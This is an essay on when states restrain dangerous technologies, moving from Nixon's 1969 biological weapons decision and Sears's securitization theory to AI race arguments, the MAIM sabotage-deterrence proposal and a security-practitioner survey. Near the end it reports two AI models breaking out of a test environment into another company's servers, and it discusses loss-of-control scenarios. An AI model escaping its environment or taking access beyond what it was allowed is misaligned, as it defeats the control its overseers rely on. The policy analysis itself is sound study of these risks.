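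Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird suggested a review of chemical and biological warfare policy, and Kissinger ordered one on May 28, 1969. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of official documents, records that Laird wanted his staff to stop saying "CBW" because it lumped two separate programs together. Kissinger's notes for a meeting on October 30, included in the collection as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, likewise listed biological weapons, chemical weapons and the Geneva Protocol as separate issues to decide. The United States had signed but never ratified the protocol, a 1925 treaty against using either kind of weapon in war. According to the minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), officials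 from the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the State Department took part.

Separating the two programs made it easier to give up biological weapons, because nobody had to give up nerve gas at the same time. Biological weapons also had few defenders, and Meselson told Statecraft that the Army's developers struggled to get any of the services to want one. A commander has to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on how large a dose makes people sick. The developers had good human data for tularemia, or rabbit fever, because conscientious objectors had let the Army infect them and then cure them with antibiotics, but they had to guess the dose for most other germs.

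Meselson probably understates how useful the weapons were. *Biological warfare*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that discusses Ed Regis's history of the program, says that Nixon ended the program just as it had "finally reached fruition". The Army had a stockpile, and large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs could spread over a very wide area. But no service had built its war plans around the weapons. Only the Joint Chiefs held out for an offensive program, and Meselson thinks they did so mainly because they never liked to set a precedent of giving something up.

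On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all use of biological weapons, destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defense. The country kept its chemical weapons and promised only not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. Kissinger's order to the departments, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also committed the United States to support a British draft treaty and to seek ratification of the Geneva Protocol. The order still allowed any offensive research necessary to plan defenses, and officials relied on this exception for their secret projects thirty years later.

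Nixon publicly justified renouncing germ weapons by saying that they could cause global epidemics and that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Privately, he told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Both reasons may have been sincere, but only the private one explains why he thought the country could safely give up the weapons.

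### Nerve gas and botulism

The announcement did not settle what to do about toxins, which are poisons made by living things, though chemists can make some of them too. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all of them, Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists could make, and the State Department wanted to keep none. According to Meselson, Kissinger recommended Laird's position, perhaps because he needed Laird's help on other issues.

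In January 1970 Meselson wrote a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", which appears in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Most of it was technical, but he added a section on the president's authority and credibility. In it he borrowed a question from a *Washington Post* editorial, which asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon decided in February to give up all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on authority and credibility was the only part that had mattered to the president, who didn't care much about toxins.

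This is Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him, so the details are uncertain. If it is roughly right, Nixon banned toxins mainly because keeping them would have embarrassed him. Embarrassment was enough because the United States lost so little by giving them up.

The military destroyed its biological stockpile over the next three years, and much of Fort Detrick became a cancer research center. The CIA ignored part of the order. One of its officials kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a Washington laboratory, and Senate investigators revealed this in 1975.

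### The convention and the Soviet program

The British draft banned biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union insisted on banning both together until March 1971. Soon afterward, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a text, and they signed the Biological Weapons Convention with Britain and many other countries on April 10, 1972. According to the Office of the Historian, Nixon's renunciation was meant to clear the way for this treaty and for the Geneva Protocol, but the Senate ratified neither in his first term. Senators disagreed with the administration about whether the protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. They approved both treaties in December 1974, and the convention took effect on March 26, 1975.

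Zanders counted only four treaties of this kind, which require states to eliminate the weapons they cover. The Virtual Biosecurity Center points out that the convention also treats every country alike, since no group of states may keep the weapons.

The negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving out provisions that were hard to agree on. The British draft had provided for UN investigations when a country claimed it had been attacked with germs. The final text provides for no inspections, and countries must take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) calls the convention "fundamentally flawed" and blames compromises the great powers made for their own security.

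The Soviet government continued its offensive biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It set up Biopreparat the next year, and the whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts that President Boris Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that the offensive program had continued throughout it.

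Meselson still thinks that a treaty without inspections is better than none. He cites a former Soviet negotiator, who asked him to imagine a committee deciding whether to start a secret program. The negotiator said that nobody would object if there were no treaty, but that if there were one, somebody from the foreign ministry would ask what would happen if other countries found out. The Soviet decision shows that this worry does not always stop a government, even one with a great deal to lose.

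Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union broke it with the largest biological weapons program in history. The answer depends on whether one is trying to explain the world's safety or a state's restraint. The world was probably in more danger from germ weapons in 1985 than in 1969. But the United States accepted a binding limit and did not restart its weapons program, even after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak gave it strong reason to suspect Soviet cheating.

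### Non-proliferation and nuclear winter

Meselson's argument about cheap weapons resembles the case for stopping the spread of nuclear ones. The Global Governance Forum (2024) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, the "cornerstone" of nuclear arms control. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. The others promised not to acquire any, and in return the five promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

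The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War, because neither wanted countries such as West Germany to have the bomb. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the high cost of a bomb.

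Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a real restraint for a country like Sweden, which had worked on a bomb and given it up. The superpowers agreed not to give nuclear weapons to other countries, but this mostly restrained those countries, and the superpowers' own arsenals kept growing for years after they signed.

In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four other scientists published calculations in *Science* showing that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun and chill whole continents for months. Later models found milder cooling, though still enough to ruin harvests. If the scientists were right, a nuclear state's own arsenal was a danger to it, because a country that destroyed its enemy could starve even if the enemy never fired back. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*,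 argues that appeals to humanity's survival succeed only if states come to see that survival as their own national interest. Nuclear winter is a very clear example of the two coinciding.

The Pentagon, however, told Congress in 1985 that the nuclear winter findings strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defense. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said that the findings had pushed him to act. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, under a treaty that lasted until 2019. The findings probably contributed to the treaty, though nobody can say how much, since Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue. The treaty covered only one class of missile and left both countries with more than enough warheads to cause a nuclear winter.

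### Sears's theory

The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why great powers sometimes agree to act on a danger to everyone but usually do not. He defended his dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023). In an earlier article, *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) had warned that thinking in terms of national security could make threats to humanity worse.

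Sears describes two accounts of a danger that compete within the great powers. Humanity securitization is an argument for joint restraint, and national securitization is an argument for getting ahead of a rival. He argues that great powers can agree on extraordinary measures when humanity securitization prevails, but put their own power and safety first when national securitization does.

He thinks three conditions decide the contest. If the balance of power is unstable, restraint looks dangerous because a rival might use the time to pull ahead. Domestic groups also matter, since generals, scientists and companies want different things and some have much better access to the government. Finally, the outcome depends on what leaders themselves believe threatens them.

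Sears studied three cases in detail. The first, international control of atomic energy, failed under poor conditions. The war had just upset the balance of power, the officials who wanted to keep an American lead had more influence than the Chicago scientists, and Truman and Stalin distrusted each other. He counted the second, the Biological Weapons Convention, as a success. By 1969 the superpowers were close to nuclear parity, few military officers cared about biological weapons, and Nixon thought the weapons dangerous and of little use. Sears judged the third case, AI since 2014, a failure because governments treated it mainly as a source of national power. Critics later used his theory against the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner.

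He also looked at other cases more briefly. He counted non-proliferation, nuclear winter and the ozone layer as at least partial successes, and climate change, biodiversity loss and the prohibition of nuclear weapons as failures.

### A problem of definition

Sears defines failure as a response by states that is not "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". This makes part of his argument close to circular, because showing that national securitization leads to failure may add little to showing that the danger remained. Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing which account prevailed before they look at the result, but that is hard to do. Nixon spoke of mankind in public and of nuclear retaliation in private, and a historian who already knows that he banned the weapons will be tempted to call the public statement decisive.

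The definition also leaves much to judgment. Sears counts the Biological Weapons Convention as a success because the great powers agreed, although it looks like a failure by the convention's own terms because the Soviet arsenal grew. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, while Sears finds two partial successes. It would be clearer to ask separately what leaders believed, what they agreed to and whether the danger fell.

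### Military usefulness as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that states give up weapons they do not much want. On this view, a weapon's usefulness determines both how leaders talk about it and whether states limit it. Leaders can speak for humanity when a weapon is worth little to them, but when it is worth a lot, they justify keeping it by pointing to a dangerous rival.

The table compares the cases. "Usefulness" means the value leaders saw in a technology at the time, which may differ from its real value.

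| Case | Usefulness to the state | Rivalry | What leaders said was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | Very high | Growing | Humanity and the nation | No agreement |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Strong but stable | Mankind in public, the nation in private | Renunciation, then a treaty |
| US chemical weapons, 1969 | Moderate | Strong but stable | Mankind in public, the nation in private | A promise not to use them first |
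| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | High | Strong but stable | Mankind in public | Signed the ban and broke it |
| Non-proliferation, 1968 | High for those who kept the bomb | Strong, with a shared interest | Mankind and the nation | Limits mainly on other states |
| Nuclear winter, 1983–1987 | High, but less for a massive attack | Strong, then easing | Humanity | One class of missile destroyed, for several reasons |

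The two American decisions of 1969 are the best test because Nixon announced them on the same day, in much the same language, and faced the same rival and the same critics. The public was angrier about chemical weapons, which had killed the sheep, yet he gave up biological weapons completely and kept chemical ones. The armed forces thought they needed chemical weapons to deter Soviet ones, but few officers thought the same of biological weapons. The United States agreed to give up chemical weapons only in 1993, after the Cold War, and finished destroying them in 2023.

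Sears's theory could accommodate this difference, since officers who value a weapon become a strong domestic group in favor of it. But then the weapon's usefulness explains much of the outcome, and the appeal to humanity explains less than he suggests.

A weapon's usefulness does not fully explain whether a state gives it up. The Soviet Union also had a huge nuclear arsenal, so on Meselson's reasoning it needed biological weapons no more than the United States did, but Soviet leaders came to the opposite conclusion. According to Alibek, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded them that new genetic methods could produce much better weapons. Soviet biology had suffered from decades of political interference, and military money offered a way to rebuild it. The two governments were in similar positions but judged the same weapons differently, partly because they listened to different scientists.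 Two of Sears's conditions, domestic groups and leaders' beliefs, help explain this difference better than the weapons themselves do.

A technology can also become more useful over time. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons have lasted. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, leaders did not agree that the bomb threatened everyone when it was new, and by the time most of them did, armies and alliances depended on it. Many people also believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, though a war would be far worse if one came. Each generation enjoys the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones, so postponing disarmament can always seem sensible.

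If this is right, the timing of Nixon's decision mattered a good deal. American biological weapons had just become practical, but no alliance relied on them and no large industry made them. Ten years later the same proposal might have met much stronger opposition.

The comparison covers only six cases, and someone else might fill in the table differently, but it still counts against the strong form of the thesis. A national security argument did lead a government to limit itself, against the advice of its own Joint Chiefs. Meselson needed to show Nixon that the weapon would help poorer countries more than it would help Americans, without having to persuade him to put humanity ahead of the United States.

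### Who speaks for humanity

Sears wanted more leaders to treat humanity as the thing at stake. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that this would be safe.

Hobson and Corry object first to the idea of a single humanity. People differ greatly in how much danger they face and how much they cause, and powerful states have often committed violence in humanity's name. Those who are already powerful will probably decide what humanity needs. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing hierarchy of states.

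They also think that the idea of security is shaped by its history more than Sears allows. It took its modern form in the 1940s around national defense, which meant using emergency powers against an enemy. Applying it to the planet may simply extend those habits. The danger increases if people treat distant risks as immediate threats, because almost anything could then justify declaring an emergency. Their example is the "vulnerable world hypothesis" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers constant surveillance of everyone as a way to stop a few people from using a very destructive technology.

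The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, and the same five are the permanent members of the Security Council. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly on the claim that it was hiding banned weapons, which inspectors never found.

The Biological Weapons Convention is much harder to fit to their argument. It gives no state a special position, has a tiny permanent staff, and creates hardly any security elite. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* describes a strong norm but little capacity to judge who is breaking it. The Soviet Union cheated so easily because nobody had the authority to inspect it.

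Sears also had something different in mind from planetary policing. According to a summary of his article, states and global political institutions would carry out means of protection that include mutual restraint and resilience. He also recognized the problem, writing in a message quoted by Belfield that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and that setting a global priority required a truly global discussion. Hobson and Corry are right that good intentions would not determine who controls an inspectorate. But national security elites already exist and control the weapons, so the choice is rarely between having a security elite and having none.

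### Treating the danger as a risk

Riskification, Corry's term for long-term precaution, has produced some firm limits. The best example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to cut their use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer before scientists had settled how bad the damage would be. Sears counts this as a success for humanity securitization, but it fits riskification at least as well. Governments met regularly to review the evidence and tightened the limits several times. They did not need to identify an enemy to do this, and no army gained from it. But the chemicals were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and manufacturers were developing substitutes, so governments were giving up little of military value.

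The 1969 review was somewhat similar. Officials from a dozen agencies compared costs and benefits over several months, without declaring an emergency. The review still led to a complete ban on a weapon, which Nixon could order only because he was commander in chief.

Genetic engineering shows where the approach is weakest. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments, and after a conference at Asilomar, California, the National Institutes of Health issued safety rules in 1976. The NIH treated the research as a risk to manage and relaxed the rules as scientists gained experience. The rules probably worked well for American laboratories, but they could not restrain Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where scientists were starting to use the same methods to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

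## How AI risk came to be described as a matter of national security

Governments treated artificial intelligence as a source of national power well before many researchers warned publicly that it might kill everyone. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 the US Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The same year, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that talk of an AI race was itself dangerous because it could lead developers to cut corners on safety, whether or not anyone was racing. People who feared the technology therefore had to argue against the established view of AI as a source of national power, which Nathan Sears thought had already prevailed.

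### The statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from MIRI, a research institute that expects catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, cites the statement as evidence that senior researchers share the worry.

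The one-sentence statement was a very pure form of humanity securitization, except that it offered no way out of the threat. It did not say who should act or what anyone should stop doing, which probably helped the signers agree. A researcher who wanted to halt development and an executive who wanted light regulation could both sign it, and the companies went on building larger models.

The statement also had no particular audience. Its two comparisons left open which institutions should respond, since governments handle pandemics mainly through health departments and nuclear war mainly through armed forces.

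### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. He thought it plausible that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run vast numbers of automated researchers, and progress would speed up until it produced superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. He expected the American government to take over AI development by then and run a secret crash program, which he called "the Project".

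The object to be protected was the United States, sometimes widened to "the free world", and the threat was China. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States "must win". He feared that China or another adversary would steal an automated AI researcher just before progress accelerated sharply. He dismissed proposals to pause development in a few words.

He acknowledged the danger from the technology, but thought researchers could learn to control superintelligent systems, perhaps within months, if they had the time. A country one or two years ahead of its rival could spend six months on safety and stay ahead, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. On this view, a country makes AI safe by winning the race, so fear of the technology is another reason to go faster.

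In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AI as capable as people through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The timing suggests that the essay had some influence, but the commission had already been warning about Chinese technology for two decades.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejected a Manhattan Project for AI but still called superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a company that prepared data for AI developers and the Pentagon.

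"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes threats from rival states, terrorists and loss of control. The last comes mainly from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Their example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. The three writers think people who start a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards will most likely lose control of it.

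Hendrycks and his co-authors also reject other plans. They argue that leaving companies alone would let terrorists get dangerous models. A voluntary pause would fail, they say, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. They also argue that a Manhattan Project for AI would need a huge site that satellites could easily see, and that China would not wait passively for the United States to finish.

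Their own proposal starts from how China would probably react if an American laboratory began an all-out effort to use AI to build more capable AI. The United States might be able to dominate China if the laboratory kept control of the result, and the AI might kill people in both countries if it did not. Chinese leaders would therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expected.

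A simple formula, which is not in the paper, makes this clearer. Let q be the chance that the laboratory loses control, L the harm to China if it does, and D the harm to China from American domination. Assuming that sabotage works, Chinese leaders would choose it if

q × L + (1 − q) × D > S

where S is the expected cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation. If L and D are both enormous, the left side is large whatever the value of q. An American optimist and a Chinese pessimist could disagree completely about whether people can control superintelligence and still predict the same Chinese response.

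The next step in the argument is that sabotage is fairly easy. Spies can find out what a laboratory is doing, insiders or hackers can quietly spoil a model's training, and open cyberattacks can disable a datacenter's cooling or power. As a last resort, a state could fire missiles. Burying a large datacenter would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

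If each government knows this, neither should start a bid for dominance, because it should not expect to finish. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the situation between the United States and China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that deterrence between AI rivals cannot be expected to stay stable without work. It recommends that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, put datacenters far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. It also recommends that they allow inspections, so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. Separately, it calls for states to track advanced AI chips to keep them from terrorists, and to manufacture more chips at home.

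Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on detecting activity that is easy to hide, a problem nuclear deterrence mostly avoids. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, takes place inside a building that may look like any other datacenter. "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks et al.) counts it as an advantage that training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But a laboratory that mistakes an attack for a software fault won't be deterred by it, so the sabotage least likely to start a war is also the least likely to deter anyone. The paper's answer is that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, which would require leaders to publicly threaten attacks they hope to carry out secretly.

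The proposal resembles Meselson's case against biological weapons, because it gives a government reasons of national interest not to build something. However, most of the limits would come from fear of a rival's attack, and a government that found a way to protect its datacenters could ignore them. Only the agreements on inspection and fortification would be restraint in the strict sense. The plan is meant to slow down a dangerous technology, but it would also give security institutions a large new job. Intelligence agencies, military hackers and, in the worst case, missile forces would watch and threaten the other side.

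### Whether to speak the language of security

People who feared AI disagreed about whether to present it as a matter of national security. In the summer of 2024, a critic applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay in a long reply. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of 7 uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three described an "existential race" with China. These counts are crude evidence. They show whom Aschenbrenner wanted to persuade better than which dangers concerned him, since he gave a whole chapter to controlling systems smarter than people.

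The critic's main charge was that Aschenbrenner presented a choice as a forecast. If enough officials believed that a race for survival was inevitable, they would start one, even against a rival that was barely competing. The American bomb project had continued after the German threat faded, and in the late 1950s American officials had feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. The United States might therefore never use a lead in AI for the months of safety work that Aschenbrenner promised, because officials who had justified the project as a matter of survival would find it very hard to slow down.

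There was also a risk of war. Aschenbrenner had written that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence, and a nuclear power that believed this might attack before its rival finished building it. The critic thought the same fear could make an agreement possible, since neither side yet had the technology or could be sure of winning. If each could watch the other closely, an implicit threat of force might keep both sides to the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the following year, although they had much less faith in treaties.

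Several readers defended Aschenbrenner, or at least his choice of audience. One thought political opposition to AI safety had become too strong to overcome without national security officials, because Republicans might listen to them when they would not listen to others. This reader wanted contact with those officials and not necessarily a Manhattan Project, but expected that contact to lead to one. Another agreed that Aschenbrenner had not proved his path was the only one, but pointed out that the critic had not shown that cooperation with China would work either. A third objected to Sears's circular definition of failure, which the critic conceded was "quite slippery".

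The critic replied that losing hope of an agreement did not justify supporting a race. Governments could still use safety tests, technical standards and legal duties, none of which requires an emergency. But they might neglect this slower work if officials came to see AI mainly as a contest with China.

The case for involving security agencies is stronger for preventing theft. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Intelligence agencies know how foreign spies work and can vet staff in ways that companies can't. The critic agreed that protecting weights was useful but thought ordinary law could require it. It can require locks and audits, but a company that has to keep out a foreign intelligence service will probably need help from its own country's intelligence agencies.

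The critic also expected national securitization to bring superintelligence sooner, because only a government would be willing to pay for it. But by early 2025, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, some of the world's most powerful corporations were already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects".

The older cases give each side some support. Meselson's success in 1969 shows that appeals to the national interest can lead to limits, but the atomic scientists made a similar appeal in 1945 and failed. AI is much closer to the bomb than to germ weapons in how highly officials value it, so Aschenbrenner's approach is riskier than the 1969 case might suggest.

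### Race claims and the safety of military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to both warnings about extinction and talk of a race. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. They argue that these claims have let AI companies and AI safety organizations decide how much risk the public should bear, and that this has lowered safety standards for military AI.

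Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. He held that experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can work backward from a limit like this to the reliability each part needs. On one common scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level may fail no more than 0.01 percent of the time.

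Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies use terms from safety engineering without their original meaning. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. AI developers have used the term for arguments that a model will not undermine its safeguards or cause a catastrophe, although there is no agreed numerical measure of either risk. Armed forces then risk judging a model by its general abilities when they need to know whether it can do a specific job reliably. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify particular aircraft designs rather than testing vehicles in general.

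Their most serious example is Gaza. They report that the Israeli army used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations and to help choose targets, although such models had a poor record with Arabic. They also argue that commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack the systems that rely on them. An army that adopts AI quickly to stay ahead of China could therefore end up weaker, which is why they call the process a self-fulfilling prophecy.

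The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 fits their argument closely. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people intend, and officials used the researchers' term here to describe a risk they considered worth taking.

The paper is less convincing about who is to blame. Israel had its own reasons to use AI in Gaza, which did not depend on the idea that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI and the chief executives of AI companies both talk about extinction, but MIRI does not want anyone to build these systems quickly, for the military or otherwise. Claims about a race with China are much more closely tied to the lower standards than claims about a threat to humanity are.

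Khlaaf and Myers West also treat many fears about what AI can do as speculative, a view that is now harder to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their point about reliability still holds, because a system that can break into a server may still make basic errors, such as mistranslating a phone call.

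Hendrycks and colleagues agree with part of the complaint, that competition makes officials accept far too much risk. They repeat a story that Arthur Compton would have called off the first atomic test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and they want governments to stay near that standard. By Starr's method, though, a threshold is of little use until someone can measure the risk, and nobody yet knows how to measure the risk from superintelligence.

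### Warnings and rivalry in China

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng found in 2021 that China's central government had securitized AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology and the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power made the message persuasive. Zeng thought the trend could undermine the government's goals for AI. The state was the securitizing actor, and the people who would build the technology were part of the audience. These roles were reversed when Vannevar Bush went to Roosevelt.

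Warnings about loss of control became more prominent in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, Zhong Yan wrote in a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that loss of control was a growing concern and no longer science fiction. Zhong Yan partly blamed American policy for leaving safety to the market. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers were warning about.

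On November 16, Qing Yuan wrote in the journal *Qiushi* that the most advanced AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing wrote that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and could even threaten human survival, and that no single country could contain such risks.

The same essay accuses "certain countries" of over-securitizing AI through export controls on technology and alliances that exclude much of the world. Qing argues that these measures have destroyed the trust needed for talks on military AI. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website urged countries to oppose any government that puts its own security above that of others. Qing thus accepts that AI may endanger humanity but rejects the American claim that China is the threat.

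This is close to what critics of Aschenbrenner say, but it also serves China's interests, since American export controls hurt China most. Qing does not mention China's use of security language at home. The proposed remedies are mild, in that countries would start with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, set safety red lines, and remain free to choose their own rules.

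jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that Qing never calls for slowing down. Meanwhile the Chinese company Zhipu says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which sounds a good deal like the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

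### What American security practitioners think

Arguments about how security officials will react to warnings usually rest on anecdotes. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of some of these officials. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The think tank invited 350 people and got 111 complete responses between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

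The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others. Nearly everyone in the sample had already worked on AI policy, so people who worry about AI are probably overrepresented. The results describe this group fairly well but not the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies as a whole.

Misuse by adversaries was among the top three AI threats for 72 percent of respondents, compared with 51 percent for automated disinformation and 39 percent for people gradually ceding decisions to AI. The respondents therefore thought first about enemies, as Wæver would expect of people in this field.

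But they also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, although the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. They gave these answers before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, so the disclosure could not have influenced them.

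Only 56 survey respondents gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they found acceptable. Of these, 61 percent put the risk at or above the acceptable level. That is about 34 people, or less than a third of the full sample. Sixteen percent of the 56 chose the same range for both answers, which leaves 45 percent who clearly thought the risk was too high.

The group favored caution in AI policy but did not oppose AI. When asked about safety and speed, 32 percent leaned toward safety, 29 percent leaned toward speed, and 38 percent wanted a balance. Only 10 percent wanted to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind Aschenbrenner expected the Project to build. Some 61 percent supported arms control for AI-enabled weapons and 10 percent opposed it, while 96 percent said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

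Many respondents also agreed with Khlaaf and Myers West that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to rely on what companies say about them. Several feared that a Manhattan Project would deepen that dependence and preferred sharing information with companies instead.

These answers count against the idea that security professionals can only think about beating a rival. But they are private opinions, and the institutions that employ these professionals can press ahead even if a third of a sample like this one thinks the risk is too high.

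### Who had accepted what by December 2026

The table separates the claims, because an audience can accept one and ignore another.

| Claim | Referent object | Audiences that accepted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Humanity | Many leading researchers; *Qiushi*, as a possibility | Calls for limits and for international cooperation |
| The United States must stay ahead of China in AI | The nation | The White House, the Pentagon and Congress's China commission | Faster military adoption |
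| States will sabotage any bid for AI dominance | States, and humanity if control fails | Uncertain; the premise that AI is a security matter has spread much further than the remedy | No clear change in policy |
| Only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons | The nation and humanity | Nearly all the surveyed practitioners, a Senate committee, and the American and Chinese presidents in 2024 | Agreement in principle on one narrow use |

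The view of AI as a national contest had the most influence on the people who control budgets and orders. President Trump's directives prioritized removing barriers to AI over adding restrictions, and a June 2026 memorandum directed the Pentagon to adopt advanced models faster. Aschenbrenner's essay contributed little to this, since American officials were already treating AI as a contest with China before he wrote it. The essay mainly gave people who feared AI a reason to side with those officials.

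The signers of 2023 did not address a particular audience or propose a measure. Later appeals on behalf of humanity were more specific. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

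President Trump has begun to use some of this language. On November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

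## Which institutions have gained money and authority over AI

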